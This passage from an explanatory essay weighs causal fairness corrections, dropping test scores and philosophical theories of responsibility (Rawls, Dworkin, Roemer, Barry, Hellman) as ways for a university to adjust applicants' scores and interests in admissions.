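A point of w must have the same effect at every value of x. The same reasoning applies to sex. Suppose a point of interest adds 3 marks for men and 1 for women. A predictor that ignores sex must give interest the same value for everyone. If that value is 2, it overstates the effect for women and understates it for men. In this case, no predictor can give a university what it wants if it wants both to disregard sex and to count interest at exactly its effect on marks.

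Edström and colleagues call their condition a strong assumption in practice and offer a program that lets the user choose how much weight to give each demand. They tested it on simulated data, running each setting 500 times. When the simulation added the attributes together, greater weight on both demands brought the predictor closer to meeting both. When it multiplied them, greater weight reduced the forbidden effect but did not bring the permitted effects closer to their real size.

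### When a fairness rule leads to a lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues object that causal fairness rules can harm the groups they should protect. Their example is the admissions graph in which race affects schooling, which they call opportunity. Opportunity affects the score directly, for example through coaching, and also through preparation for college, which helps an applicant graduate. The committee sees only race and the score, and selective correction blocks only the direct path from opportunity to the score. (Opportunity is a recanting witness here, because it would have to change for the score and stay the same for preparation. The researchers could still calculate the effect because they had written the equations themselves.)

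They simulated 100,000 applicants. One racial group, the target group, had fewer opportunities on average. They looked for the best policy that each fairness rule allowed. A policy's value was the expected number of graduates among those admitted, plus a quarter of a graduate for each admitted member of the target group.

To compare policies without relying on that bonus, the researchers used Pareto dominance. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every decision-maker considered would prefer another policy that fits the same limit on places. These decision-makers all want more graduates but differ in how much they value diversity, from not at all to very highly. Every fair policy in the simulation was strongly dominated, so the college could have both admitted more of the target group and produced more graduates. The researchers prove that this happens for almost every possible distribution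 of applicants under several causal rules, including full and path-specific correction. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning roughly that exceptions require an exact coincidence.

Under the rules for full and path-specific correction, the best policy was a lottery that ignored test scores. The reason is easiest to see for full correction, which requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance she would have had if her race had been different. The applicants with the highest chance might be the top scorers in one group. If any of them could have had any score as a member of the other group, their counterfactual chance is an average over all the scores in that group. This average can equal the highest chance only if everyone in the other group has that chance. The remaining applicants in the first group must then have it too, because their counterfactual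 chance is also an average over the other group. With places for a fifth of the applicants, everyone gets a 20% chance.

Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that blocking only the path from opportunity to the test score has the same result. But their worked equations for this path change only the applicant's score and keep her recorded race. On that reading, the argument implies equal chances only within each race, so the college could run two lotteries, one for each race, with different odds and no use of scores.

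The college could easily improve on a lottery like this by keeping the number of places for each group and giving them to the highest scorers in that group. It would get more graduates and the same diversity. If it then moved a few places to the target group, it could have more graduates and more diversity than under the lottery. Adding other attributes does not necessarily help. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, under the rule it could select by age but still not by score.

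The argument for a lottery fails if everyone's score would change by the same known amount if they belonged to the other group. Suppose every woman would score four points higher as a man, and every man four points lower as a woman. The university can then admit women with at least 84 points and men with at least 88, and no applicant would get a different result as the other sex.

The correction in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* assumes exactly this kind of shift. Its formula, a′ = g(s′) + (a − g(s)), can be rearranged:

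a′ − a = g(s′) − g(s)

The right-hand side contains only the group averages, so the change is the same for every woman. If the averages are 80 and 84, the change is four points. As long as higher scores improve an applicant's chances, admitting those with the best corrected predictions is the same as setting two cut-offs four points apart. The paper's simulation nearly fits the assumption, because being a man adds two points to every score, except where the limits of the scale prevent it. Assuming that applicants keep their rank would also avoid the lottery, because each woman would again have only one counterfactual score.

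In Nilforoshan and colleagues' model, every undominated policy also uses separate cut-offs. In their example, a pair of cut-offs is undominated only if it admits at least as many of the target group as the policy that produces the most graduates. A constant shift therefore makes it possible, though not certain, that a corrected policy is both fair by the rule and undominated.

Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare because race affects scores in complex ways. They are probably right, since some students gain more from coaching than others. A university could apply the fairness rule to averages over larger groups of applicants instead of to every combination of race and score. The proof of the lottery no longer applies in that case, but the policies are typically still dominated.

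The objection applies to full and selective correction alike, so it does not help a university choose between them. It also depends on measuring policies only by graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks a university owes a place to an applicant who did more with less preparation might accept a worse result on both. But a university that corrects scores to help a group should check how many of that group it would admit under other policies, because satisfying a fairness rule does not guarantee that the group does well.

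### The cost in accuracy

Wang, Sridhar and Blei tested their predictors on the Adult dataset, with sex and race as the protected attributes. The gap in the table is the average difference between a person's predicted chance of a high income if they were in the advantaged group and if they were in the disadvantaged group, allowing their other attributes to change with the group.

| Predictor | Effects removed | Gap (percentage points) | Accuracy |
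|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | None | 16.2 | 78.6% |
| Trained without sex and race | Direct | 14.8 | 77.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Direct | 14.1 | 77.4% |
| Affirmative action | All | 0 | 77.1% |
| Kusner and colleagues' method | All | 0 | 75.1% |

Removing the direct effect lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and narrowed the gap by only about two points. Removing the other fourteen effects lowered accuracy by another 0.3 points. A selective correction would probably fall somewhere between the equal opportunity and affirmative action predictors, so accuracy is hardly a reason to prefer one choice of paths over another on these records. The correction method affects accuracy more. Kusner and colleagues' method also removes all effects but is two points less accurate, because it uses only the part of each affected attribute that group membership does not explain.

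These are the same records on which Zanna and colleagues' three procedures disagreed, so a gap of zero is zero according to the graph that the researchers assumed. Accuracy here means agreement with recorded incomes. If discrimination lowered some of those incomes, a predictor has to disagree with the records to avoid repeating the discrimination. Likewise, an admissions method that matched every past decision of a biased committee would be rated perfectly accurate, even though it repeated all of the committee's bias.

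The simulations by Edström and colleagues show what it costs to remove a single path and keep the others. In the simpler setting, the protected attribute lowers the outcome directly, which is not allowed, and raises it through a mediator, which is. A third attribute, correlated with the protected one, also raises the outcome. The average squared error of different predictors follows from the equations, leaving out random noise in the outcome:

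| Predictor | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Uses everything | 0 |
| Leaves out the protected attribute and refits the rest | 0.6 |
| Removes the direct effect and keeps the others at their real size | 2 |
| Predicts the average for everyone | 3 |

Refitting the predictor without the protected attribute appears to lose much less accuracy than properly removing the attribute's direct effect, because the other two attributes partly reveal the missing one and bring back some of the forbidden effect. This lowers the weight on the mediator from 1 to 0.4. In admissions, a university that simply deleted sex from its data could give interest less than half its real weight, although it had meant to leave interest alone.

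### Dropping the score instead of correcting it

A university could stop asking for test scores instead of correcting them. Garg, Li and Monachou (2026), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, compare the two approaches in a model where two groups have the same average skill and the same spread of skill. The university sees several imperfect measures of skill, such as grades, letters and a test score. It knows how much each measure understates or overstates each group's skill on average and fully corrects for this, much as the additive correction does.

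The disadvantaged group gets less than its share of places if the school has less precise information about its members. When the school knows little about an applicant, its best estimate of her skill stays close to the average. Few applicants from that group then look outstanding, and a selective school admits only those who do. Adding the same number of points to each of their scores cannot fix this, because it raises the group's average without making the information more precise.

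An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Two groups are the same size, and skill has a standard deviation of 10 points in both. The test measures skill with a typical error of 5.8 points for everyone. The rest of the application has the same typical error for the advantaged group but 10 points for the disadvantaged group, perhaps because the school does not know the disadvantaged students' teachers. The school can admit a tenth of all students.

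| Policy | Disadvantaged group's share of places |
|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 48% |
| Test required, two-thirds of the disadvantaged group can take it | 38% |
| Test required, half of the disadvantaged group can take it | 32% |
| Test dropped | 39% |

Dropping the test loses the disadvantaged group nine percentage points if everyone can take it, but gains the group seven if only half of its members can. It makes little difference to the group when around two-thirds of its members can take the test. That is close to Hyman's estimate, which Garg and colleagues cite, that for every ten poor American students who score high enough for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither test.

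Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, dropping the test increases diversity if and only if the share of the disadvantaged group with access to it is below a threshold, which depends on how informative the test and the rest of the application are. If everyone has access, dropping the test always lowers the average skill of the students admitted from each group. Diversity can still rise or fall, because the test may be less informative about the disadvantaged group than the rest of the application is. The most skilled students in both groups become less likely to be admitted, and above a certain skill level the gap between the groups' chances of admission grows.

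A university that objects to unequal coaching can drop the test, but this removes all the other information in the score along with the effect of coaching. The university then has to rely more on letters and essays, which may have biases of their own. The case for dropping the test is stronger when the main problem is that some students never take it, since no correction can help an applicant who has no score. In simulations based on student records from the University of Texas at Austin, Garg and colleagues found realistic settings in which dropping the test improved both average skill and fairness, and others in which it made both worse.

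## Are applicants responsible for their preparation and interests?

The usual argument for correcting scores and leaving interests alone is that people should not lose out through circumstances they could not control, but may bear the results of their own choices. On this view, a girl is responsible for choosing to apply for literature but not for which mathematics teacher she had. In *Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) trace this kind of argument to the conservative objection that making everyone equally well off would ignore what people had done and what they wanted. From John Rawls onwards, egalitarian philosophers accepted much of this objection and tried to determine which inequalities people are responsible for. They mostly agree about preparation, at least when someone else failed to provide it, but disagree about interests.

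### Equal talent and equal willingness

Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects whatever their social background. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, borrow a formal version from economics. For any two circumstances c and c′ and any level of effort e,

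F(· | c, e) = F(· | c′, e)

F is the distribution of results that people can expect under a policy. "Effort" is a loose name for e, which covers everything that may legitimately affect the result, including talent and ambition. If sex is the circumstance, women and men who are equally able and keen should have the same chance of admission. Worse teaching for women violates this condition because it lowers the scores of women who are just as able and keen as the men. A difference in interests doesn't violate it, because even if fewer women are keen on engineering and so fewer get in, each woman has the same chance as an equally able and keen man.

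So Rawls seems to support selective correction, but willingness poses a difficulty. Heidari and colleagues point out that the formula requires effort to be inherent in a person and unaffected by circumstances. Yet Rawls wrote that even the willingness to make an effort depends on happy family and social circumstances. Suppose a girl's parents laughed when she said she wanted to build engines. The university could go by the willingness she has now, or by the willingness she would have had if they had taken her seriously. If it does the latter, it has to correct interests too.

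Other parts of Rawls's theory favour taking willingness as it is. He regarded the choice of a life plan as the individual's own business, and wanted society to distribute "primary goods", the things people need for any plan. He also assumed, in a passage that Arneson quotes, that people enter positions other than their starting places voluntarily. Arneson finds it puzzling that Rawls treats income and wealth as a starting place, since they result from choices as much as from birth. Rawls asks which principles people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides morally arbitrary facts about them. Roemer and Trannoy find it inconsistent that the veil also hides people's life plans, since Rawls holds people responsible for those.

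It is also unclear whether Rawls's principle requires a university to adjust anything. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, read it as a principle about chances to develop one's talents from childhood onwards. It is too late to provide those chances by the time someone applies, so computer scientists have reinterpreted the principle as a reason to ignore qualifications that reflect unequal chances. Adding four points to a woman's score to make up for teaching she should have had may get her the place, but it does not teach her the mathematics she missed.

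### Preferences and luck

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, made the most explicit case against correcting for interests. In two articles from 1981, he separated a person's resources from her preferences. Resources include money, talents and the family she grew up in. He argued that society should compensate people who have fewer resources, but that people are responsible for the preferences they identify with. Someone who loves champagne, and is glad to, has no claim to more money than someone who is happy with beer. Dworkin made an exception for addictions and compulsions, which people would rather not have.

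Dworkin's rule gives no correction to a woman who prefers literature and is content with that preference. It might give one to a woman who would like to study engineering but panics when she sees an equation, and who regards the panic as something that happened to her. The university would have to ask applicants how they feel about their own preferences and fears to tell the two cases apart, and applicants would soon learn which answer earned points.

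Dworkin also proposed a way to decide how much compensation people should get. He imagined an insurance market in which each person has a representative who knows the person's preferences but not their resources. A representative who knew that her client would love literature, but not which school the client would attend, could insure against a bad school but not against the love of literature, which is already certain. This matches selective correction closely, but Roemer and Trannoy show that the payments can go to the wrong person. In their example, Andrea gets twice as much welfare as Bob from the same wealth, because Bob has a handicap. If the representatives are moderately cautious, the insurance gives Andrea two-thirds of all the wealth, because she benefits more from it. A similar scheme for schools might send extra coaching to the students who gain most from it rather than to those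 with the worst teachers. Dworkin replied in 1985 that he would not use the insurance market in cases like this, but he would then need a way to recognise them beforehand.

G. A. Cohen accepted that people can be responsible for some inequalities but disagreed with Dworkin about which ones. He thought an inequality is just only if it comes from choices people can sensibly be held responsible for, and that many preferences do not come from such choices. Roemer and Trannoy mention a medically recognised syndrome in which a brain injury causes a craving for expensive food, a taste the patient did not choose but might be delighted to have.

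The example closest to admissions is a child from a poor family who does badly at an underfunded school and comes to dislike education. John Roemer, an economist, discusses a similar child in a 1995 essay in Boston Review. The child sees his dislike of education as part of who he is, so Dworkin would presumably hold him responsible for the low income that follows, but Cohen and Roemer would not. If a girl loses interest in physics because nobody at her school teaches it well, the same reasoning supports correcting for her loss of interest, even if she now says that physics bores her.

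Richard Arneson, whose position is close to Cohen's, argued in 1989 that society should equalise people's opportunities for welfare and then accept the differences that follow from their choices. *Measuring educational inequality of opportunity* (Asadullah, Trannoy and colleagues, 2021) cites his later idea of an "age of consent", before which people should not be held responsible for their effort. If that age is 18, nearly everything in a school leaver's application predates it, including the evenings she spent revising, and a university could hardly use her record to select her at all. If the age is 16, her choice of subjects for the last two years of school may count, but the interest behind it probably formed earlier.

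Roemer's essay uses a family example to show when people can be held responsible for their interests. A parent of three gives extra teaching to a child who learns slowly and extra time to one with emotional difficulties, until all three have had equal opportunities. As adults, Alicia wants to teach music, Bob wants to climb Everest, and Karl wants to be a concert violinist, although he has no more musical talent than Alicia. Because they formed these plans after the parent had equalised their opportunities, the parent can fairly leave them equal shares of the estate, even though Alicia's plan is much cheaper.

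A university that corrects scores but leaves interests alone cannot easily say that applicants are responsible for their interests. It corrects scores because it believes that girls had worse preparation, and the schools that prepared them badly may also have shaped what they wanted to study. The two policies are easier to justify together if the unequal preparation was late and narrow, such as a few weeks of paid test coaching, than if it was years of worse mathematics teaching.

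Other egalitarians reject this approach entirely. An essay in Boston Review (2023) calls equality of opportunity inadequate because it leads to policies meant to let only individual choice affect people's shares. Someone who agrees with the essay might care less about why a woman chose literature than about how far her pay will fall below an engineer's.

### Ranking applicants within their group

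Roemer's own proposal avoids asking which of a student's actions were free. A society lists the circumstances for which it does not hold people responsible and divides the population into "types" of people who share them. Everything else that affects a person's result counts as effort. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, measures effort by a person's rank within her type, because nobody is responsible for how much effort is usual in her type. In his example, effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. An effort of 1.25 puts a person at the top of the disadvantaged type but below three-quarters of the advantaged type.

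Suppose a university measures interest in engineering by how many hours a week students spend on related activities, such as robotics clubs or repairing things. The figures are invented.

| Percentile within own sex | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 50th | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| 80th | 4 hours | 8 hours |

A woman who reports spending 4 hours is at the 80th percentile of women, and a man who reports 5 is at the 50th percentile of men. Roemer's method ranks her above him and treats her as equal to a man who reports 8 hours.

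Roemer's method corrects interests as thoroughly as scores. Leaving hours out of the calculation would not prevent this, because Roemer doesn't need to measure effort separately. He assumes that more effort always improves the result, so he can infer a person's rank in effort from her rank in results. A university that ranks women's total index against other women's and men's against other men's removes every difference between the two distributions, including any caused by the effect of sex on interests. If the university took sex off the list of circumstances to protect interests, it would also lose the correction to scores. So Roemer's method cannot produce a selective correction unless the university adds another reason for treating interests differently.

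The justification is strongest when hardly anyone in a group does something. In the main example of Roemer's 1995 essay, the typical female professor has smoked for 8 years and the typical male steelworker for 30, and Roemer considers them equally responsible for their smoking. If every steelworker had smoked for 30 years, Roemer would say that not smoking had never been a real option for them. Similarly, if no girl at a school belongs to the robotics club, it would be odd to say that each girl had freely decided against joining.

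This argument is weaker when the groups just have different interests. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) imagines a man who misses out on a job interview after the employer adjusts its program, and who points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. The man with 5 hours of engineering activity could likewise complain that he did more than the woman with 4. Binns argues that such conflicts usually come from unstated assumptions about what was unfair. Here the assumption is that 4 hours took more determination for her than 5 hours did for him. That is plausible if the clubs were unfriendly to girls. If the clubs were welcoming and most girls preferred the orchestra, the percentiles mainly reflect taste and his complaint is stronger.

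The ranking also depends on who is in the group. Women who apply for engineering may have ignored a lot of discouragement, so they may be keener than the men who apply. Suppose the women applicants spend 6 hours on average and the men 5. If the university ranks applicants only against others of the same sex, a woman with 6 hours counts as average, and the method takes credit away from her. She would rank much higher among all girls her age, but a university usually has records only of applicants.

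Sex is also only one circumstance. Trannoy (2017), in *Equality of Opportunity*, notes that if a society leaves a circumstance off its list, the effect of that circumstance can be mistaken for effort. The woman at the 80th percentile may owe her 4 hours to a school with a well-equipped workshop. Roemer reports a study with Julian Betts that calculated how the United States would have had to divide school spending in the late 1960s to equalise young men's later wages. When they grouped the men by parents' education, the most disadvantaged children needed about five times as much as the most advantaged. Yet Black men would still have made up 35.3% of the lowest-paid fifth, compared with 38.1% in the actual data. It seems the policy would have had to consider race as well to narrow the racial gap further. Roemer calls the result suggestive, since some combination of other characteristics might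 capture most of the effects of race.

Arif Khan and colleagues recommend Roemer's ranking for college admissions, in which the college takes the top candidates from each group. They say its main drawback is that comparing a rank among women with a rank among men does not show which applicant is better qualified. Roemer would treat applicants at the same percentile of their groups as equal, which in practice means admitting the same share of each group. But a department that needs students who can already solder or program may not regard them as equally ready.

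A policy can also reduce the effect of circumstances without sorting individuals by group. Roemer and Trannoy describe a hypothetical health ministry that wants rich and poor people to have equal opportunities for a long life, in a country where only the poor get tuberculosis. The ministry spends $13,027 on each case of tuberculosis and $686 on each case of cancer, and hospitals don't have to ask whether a patient is poor. If the ministry only wanted the highest average life expectancy, it would spend $10,571 on each case of tuberculosis and $1,915 on each case of cancer. A university could similarly give less weight to activities that few girls have had the chance to try. This would apply to all applicants, so a girl who had spent years in the robotics club would also get less credit for it.

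None of this tells a university what belongs on the list. Roemer leaves that to each society, and expects the United States to list fewer circumstances than Sweden. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2024) gives the task of identifying the important circumstances to the researcher. Knowledge can change the list: the 1995 essay suggests adding a person's biological susceptibility to nicotine once doctors can measure it. But a society that regards girls' interests as natural might see no reason to correct them, and Roemer's procedure would not show that it was wrong. (What people in fact consider someone's own responsibility is a separate question, which surveys can address.)

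### Does it matter where effort comes from?

Brian Barry, a political philosopher, objected to discounting effort because of its source. He and Roemer disagreed about Asian students who work hard at school because their parents press them to. Roemer answered that this pressure is part of the students' environment and outside their control. In a passage that Trannoy quotes, he wrote that a policy should respect the effort that would remain "if we could somehow disembody individuals from their circumstances". Barry replied that effort due to family pressure is no less admirable or deserving of reward.

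On Barry's view, the man with 5 hours of engineering activity should get credit for all 5 because he gave up the time, even if he only started because his father insisted. Ranking him against other men also makes his credit depend on what they do. If the boys around him take up robotics, his percentile falls even though he works as hard as before.

Roemer cannot answer just by calling parental pressure luck. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that neutralising luck does not in itself provide a reason for equality, and Roemer and Trannoy largely accept this. They say their view rests on desert, with rewards going to people according to how hard they try. A critic might add that being a hard worker is also luck, but Roemer and Trannoy choose not to use "luck" that way. Barry and Roemer both believe that effort deserves reward, but disagree about whether to measure it by what someone did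 or by how far she exceeded what was usual for people in her position. Barry's measure seems right for praising someone, while Roemer's seems better for estimating what she would do with a fairer chance, provided that the group differences come from unequal chances.

Asadullah and colleagues add that Barry would also compensate the students who had no such pressure from their parents. This makes the two views more similar in admissions than they first appear, because when places are limited, giving every woman an extra three hours produces the same ranking as deducting three hours from every man. Barry's view differs only if the compensation happens outside admissions, for example through engineering courses for girls before they apply.

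Adam Swift, another political philosopher, defends what parents pass on to their children through everyday family life. As Trannoy reports, Swift argues that preventing such interactions would violate the family's autonomy in a way that stopping parents from leaving money to their children would not. A correction in admissions is less intrusive than preventing the interactions, because a father can still spend his weekends repairing cars with his son, even though the university gives the son less credit for it.

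Jusot, Tubeuf and Trannoy (2013) used health survey data in *Circumstances and Efforts* to test how much these disagreements matter in practice. They divided the explained inequality in health between circumstances and effort as Roemer, Barry and Swift would each recommend. The three methods gave similar shares.

Asadullah and colleagues found much the same for the test scores of secondary school pupils in rural Bangladesh. Their measures of effort included whether a pupil often handed in incomplete homework or paid no attention in class. They followed Barry by using these measures as recorded, and Roemer by using only the part of each measure that pupils' circumstances did not predict. The table shows shares of the variation in scores that their fullest model explains.

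| Source of variation | Barry | Roemer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: effort, talent and preferences | 35.2% | 32.2% |
| Mathematics: family circumstances | 26.9% | 30.5% |
| English: effort, talent and preferences | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| English: family circumstances | 27.7% | 31.3% |

The shares barely change because pupils' effort had little to do with their family background. The researchers warn that this may not be true elsewhere, and that their figures show associations, not causes. The result is weak evidence about interests, which may differ greatly between the sexes.

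Even a small share of the variation in interest can greatly affect who gets in. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and interest follows a bell curve within each sex, with an average of 4 for women and 6 for men and a standard deviation of 2 for both. Sex then accounts for only a fifth of the variation in interest. If the university admits the most interested tenth, women get about 13% of the places when it uses the ratings as they are, as Barry would, and 50% when it ranks each sex separately, as Roemer would.

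### When few options shape an interest

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to like what one can have, because the fox does not notice that his opinion of the grapes depends on his failure to reach them. A girl whose school offers no physics could come to find physics dull in the same way.

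Martha Nussbaum argued in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that governments should not use such preferences as a guide, because women who have never had an opportunity may not miss it. She proposed that governments instead secure certain capabilities for everyone, meaning real opportunities to do and be various things, and let people decide whether to use them. The idea of capabilities comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Roemer and Trannoy explain it by comparing a rich man on hunger strike with a poor man who is starving. The two men may be equally hungry, but only the rich man could eat. By the same reasoning, a woman who turns down engineering after good physics teaching differs from one who never had such teaching, even if both apply to study literature.

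Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) warns against treating people with adaptive preferences as if they could not think for themselves. Many have made a reasonable decision in a bad situation. A girl may like engineering but choose literature because she expects, perhaps correctly, to be the only woman in the laboratory. Khader recommends working out with people what they want and what stands in their way. For a university, that might mean improving the engineering department before adjusting anyone's application.

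This warning matters because a university that corrects by group has to attribute interests to applicants who never expressed them. If it raises every woman's recorded interest in engineering, it also raises the scores of women who had every opportunity to pursue engineering and preferred something else. It also treats women's interest in literature as needing an explanation but not men's interest in engineering, although boys may choose engineering because people around them laughed at poetry.

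How disrespectful a correction is depends on how the university uses it. If a woman applies for literature and the university offers her engineering instead, it overrides her choice. If she applies for engineering with 4 hours of activity and the university counts them as 8 because the local clubs discouraged girls, it helps her get what she asked for, even if it is wrong about why she did less.

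So crediting discouraged interest is easiest to defend for people who apply for the subject anyway. Unfortunately, they are not the people whom discouragement affected most. A girl who lost all interest in engineering at twelve will not apply for it, and extra points for engineering applicants cannot reach her. Cohen's argument about the poor child applies to her with full force, but it supports better schools more than it supports a different admissions formula. (How much girls' interests would change with better schools is a matter for measurement.)

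The table shows how each view would treat differences between women and men in admissions. It assumes that women had worse teaching and coaching.

| View | Scores | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls, taking willingness as it is | Correct | Leave |
| Rawls, allowing for the effect of upbringing on willingness | Correct | Correct |
| Dworkin | Correct | Leave, unless the applicant would rather not have the interest |
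| Cohen | Correct | Correct if they do not come from choices she can sensibly answer for |
| Arneson | Correct | Correct if they formed before the age of consent |
| Roemer, with sex as a circumstance | Correct, including differences in effort | Correct |
| Barry | Correct for teaching and coaching, but not for effort | Leave the credit for effort, whatever prompted it |

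## Arguments from past injustice and from the purpose of admissions

A university can justify a correction without deciding what applicants are responsible for. It might argue that a score is inaccurate, that acting on the score would make an earlier injustice worse, or that admitting different students would better serve the university's purpose. These arguments support corrections of different sizes, and some give no reason to treat scores and interests differently.

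### Correcting a score because it is inaccurate

Someone who thinks places should go strictly by ability still has a reason to correct a score that misstates ability. If coaching teaches applicants to guess well on multiple-choice questions, coached applicants score higher without knowing any more mathematics. (How much coaching does this is a matter for measurement.)

Unequal schooling can create real differences in knowledge, because students with better teachers usually learn more. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that changes the facts. Managers who give women worse reviews than they give equally good men produce inaccurate data, which better measurement can correct. But an underfunded school may leave its pupils with fewer skills, and better measurement doesn't solve that problem, because accurate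 data will still show that they have fewer.

Suppose men average 84 points and women 80, as before. One point of the gap comes from men's coaching in test technique and three from their better mathematics teaching. The accuracy argument supports raising a woman's score of 85 to 86, while correcting for all unequal preparation would raise it to 89. The two corrections would be equal only if men's better preparation had taught them no extra mathematics.

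"Ability" can also mean what an applicant will be able to do by the end of the course. If women who had worse teaching catch up at university, their scores understate how well they will do. An accurate correction would then add more than one point, and could add all four if they catch up completely. A university can check whether they catch up by looking at the later marks of the students it admits.

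Estimating skill accurately can also put women at a disadvantage. A high score usually reflects some luck, so the best estimate of an applicant's skill lies between her score and the average for similar applicants. In this example, women's average skill is 80 and men's is 83, after the university subtracts the point that men gain from coaching. The table compares a woman and a man who both score 85.

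| Estimate of skill | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Score as recorded | 85 | 85 |
| Score without the effect of coaching | 85 | 84 |
| If 80% of the distance from the group's average is real | 84 | 83.8 |
| If 70% of the distance is real | 83.5 | 83.7 |

Removing the effect of coaching puts the woman a point ahead. Allowing for luck then removes most of her lead because her group had worse teaching, and would remove all of it if the test were less reliable. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, makes the related point that in selection generally, members of disadvantaged groups are scarce among the people who will perform best, and usually even scarcer among those whom a predictor can identify in advance.

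A university that gives accuracy as its reason for correcting the effect of coaching therefore has to explain why it does not also allow for luck in this way. It could refuse on principle to judge an applicant's skill by her sex, but it already uses her sex to estimate how much coaching she had. The university could avoid this difficulty by recording how much coaching each applicant actually had.

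A woman's statement that she wants to study literature is accurate even if her upbringing shaped the wish, so this argument gives no reason to correct it. Indirect measures of interest are less reliable. Hours spent at a robotics club understate the interest of a girl whose school has no club, and a university could correct them for that reason. Accuracy supports the policy Wang, Sridhar and Blei suggested, which is to correct scores but not interests, though with a smaller correction to the scores.

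### Making an earlier injustice worse

Hellman thinks the history behind a score can matter even when the score is accurate. She argues that we have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. Someone compounds an injustice by basing a decision on it, or its immediate effects, in a way that adds to the harm.

Hellman's first example is a life insurer that charges a woman called Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die during the year. The insurer did not abuse her, but its decision makes the abuse cost her money as well. In another example, Aliyah went to a school that received an unjustly small share of public money, and an employer rejects her because she lacks the skills for the job. The employer cares about her skills, not her schooling, but Hellman argues that it still bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice, since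 it chooses its own hiring criteria and knows that some applicants have had unjustly poor schooling.

An admissions office that rejects a woman for a low mathematics score is in much the same position as Aliyah's employer. If unjustly poor teaching lowered her score, Hellman's principle gives the office a reason to discount it. That reason applies to the three points that the accuracy argument leaves in place.

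The principle does not determine how many points to add, because other reasons can outweigh it. Employers have good reasons to want skilled staff, and Hellman accepts that the principle may help only candidates whose skills are just below those of their competitors. She suggests that it explains why many people think admissions officials should favour slightly less qualified applicants from historically disadvantaged groups. The principle would fit the practice of using past injustice to choose between applicants with similar scores. It fits less well with adding exactly the number of points that a causal model attributes to poor teaching, since that number does not depend on what the course requires.

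Hellman's principle can also apply to interests. She suggests that women's tendency to choose lower-paid fields could result from injustice if other people steer them there. In the earlier example where applying for engineering earns extra points, a literature applicant whose teachers steered her away from engineering loses those points because of the steering. An applicant who never wanted to be an engineer has no such complaint. So the principle supports correcting scores and leaving interests uncorrected only if unjust treatment caused the difference in scores but not the difference in interests.

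Nobody can be sure that injustice is the cause for a particular applicant. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason against compounding injustice is weaker when injustice is a less likely cause. She limits her claim to injustice and leaves open whether compounding misfortune is also wrong. If a girl learned little physics because her teacher was ill for a year, her case for a correction depends on whether it is.

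Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Hellman's cases seem bad partly because the decision adds to the burdens of people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, which would be just as bad if their troubles came from misfortune. They also seem bad, Eidelson suggests, because someone who makes use of an injustice seems to accept it. Eidelson gives the example of a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice but loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. The decision causes the same unease even though it does not add to an injustice that she suffered.

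A correction by group would give this applicant points too, although Hellman's principle provides no reason for them unless the university has to guess at her history. Because the principle concerns victims of injustice, it fits an individual review of applications better than a fixed number of points for everyone of one race or sex.

### Would the evidence still be useful in a just society?

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, object that Hellman's principle fails to distinguish cases that seem morally different. They compare two systems for directing police patrols. One predicts crime from historical records, while the other uses cameras spread evenly across a city to detect crimes that have just happened. The predictive system seems less fair, even though both compound injustice by sending more police to minority neighbourhoods, where segregation and lack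 of investment have raised crime rates.

Loi and colleagues explain the difference by asking whether the evidence would still be informative without the injustice. If nobody had segregated the city and denied some areas investment, a camera would still show who committed a crime, but the locations of past crimes would be much less useful for predicting future ones.

Their test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about an outcome.
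2. Ask whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative there.
4. The evidence passes if it would, and fails if it would not.

Loi and colleagues designed the test mainly for punitive uses of evidence, such as sending police, and also apply it to health care. Using it in admissions extends it beyond these uses. Rejection disadvantages the applicant but is not a punishment, and the closest of their cases is the rationing of a scarce drug. The table shows the results of applying the test to three kinds of evidence about how well an applicant would do in engineering.

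| Evidence | Likely reason it predicts success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | The course requires mathematics | Passes |
| Postcode | Segregation has put some applicants in worse schools | Fails |
| Declared interest in engineering | Students work harder at what they like | Passes |

The mathematics score passes even if unjust schooling lowered it. Loi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a drug works less well for people with type 2 diabetes. Injustice partly explains why diabetes is more common in disadvantaged communities, but the drug would work less well for people with diabetes in any society. They conclude that doctors can take diabetes into account when the drug is scarce, and that governments should deal with the causes of the disease.

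Low income and unstable housing can also predict that a drug will work badly, because some patients have trouble getting to appointments or storing medicine. This evidence fails the test, since these obstacles would disappear in a fairer society. A hospital can often remove them by providing transport or help with housing, so Loi and colleagues recommend this instead of refusing treatment.

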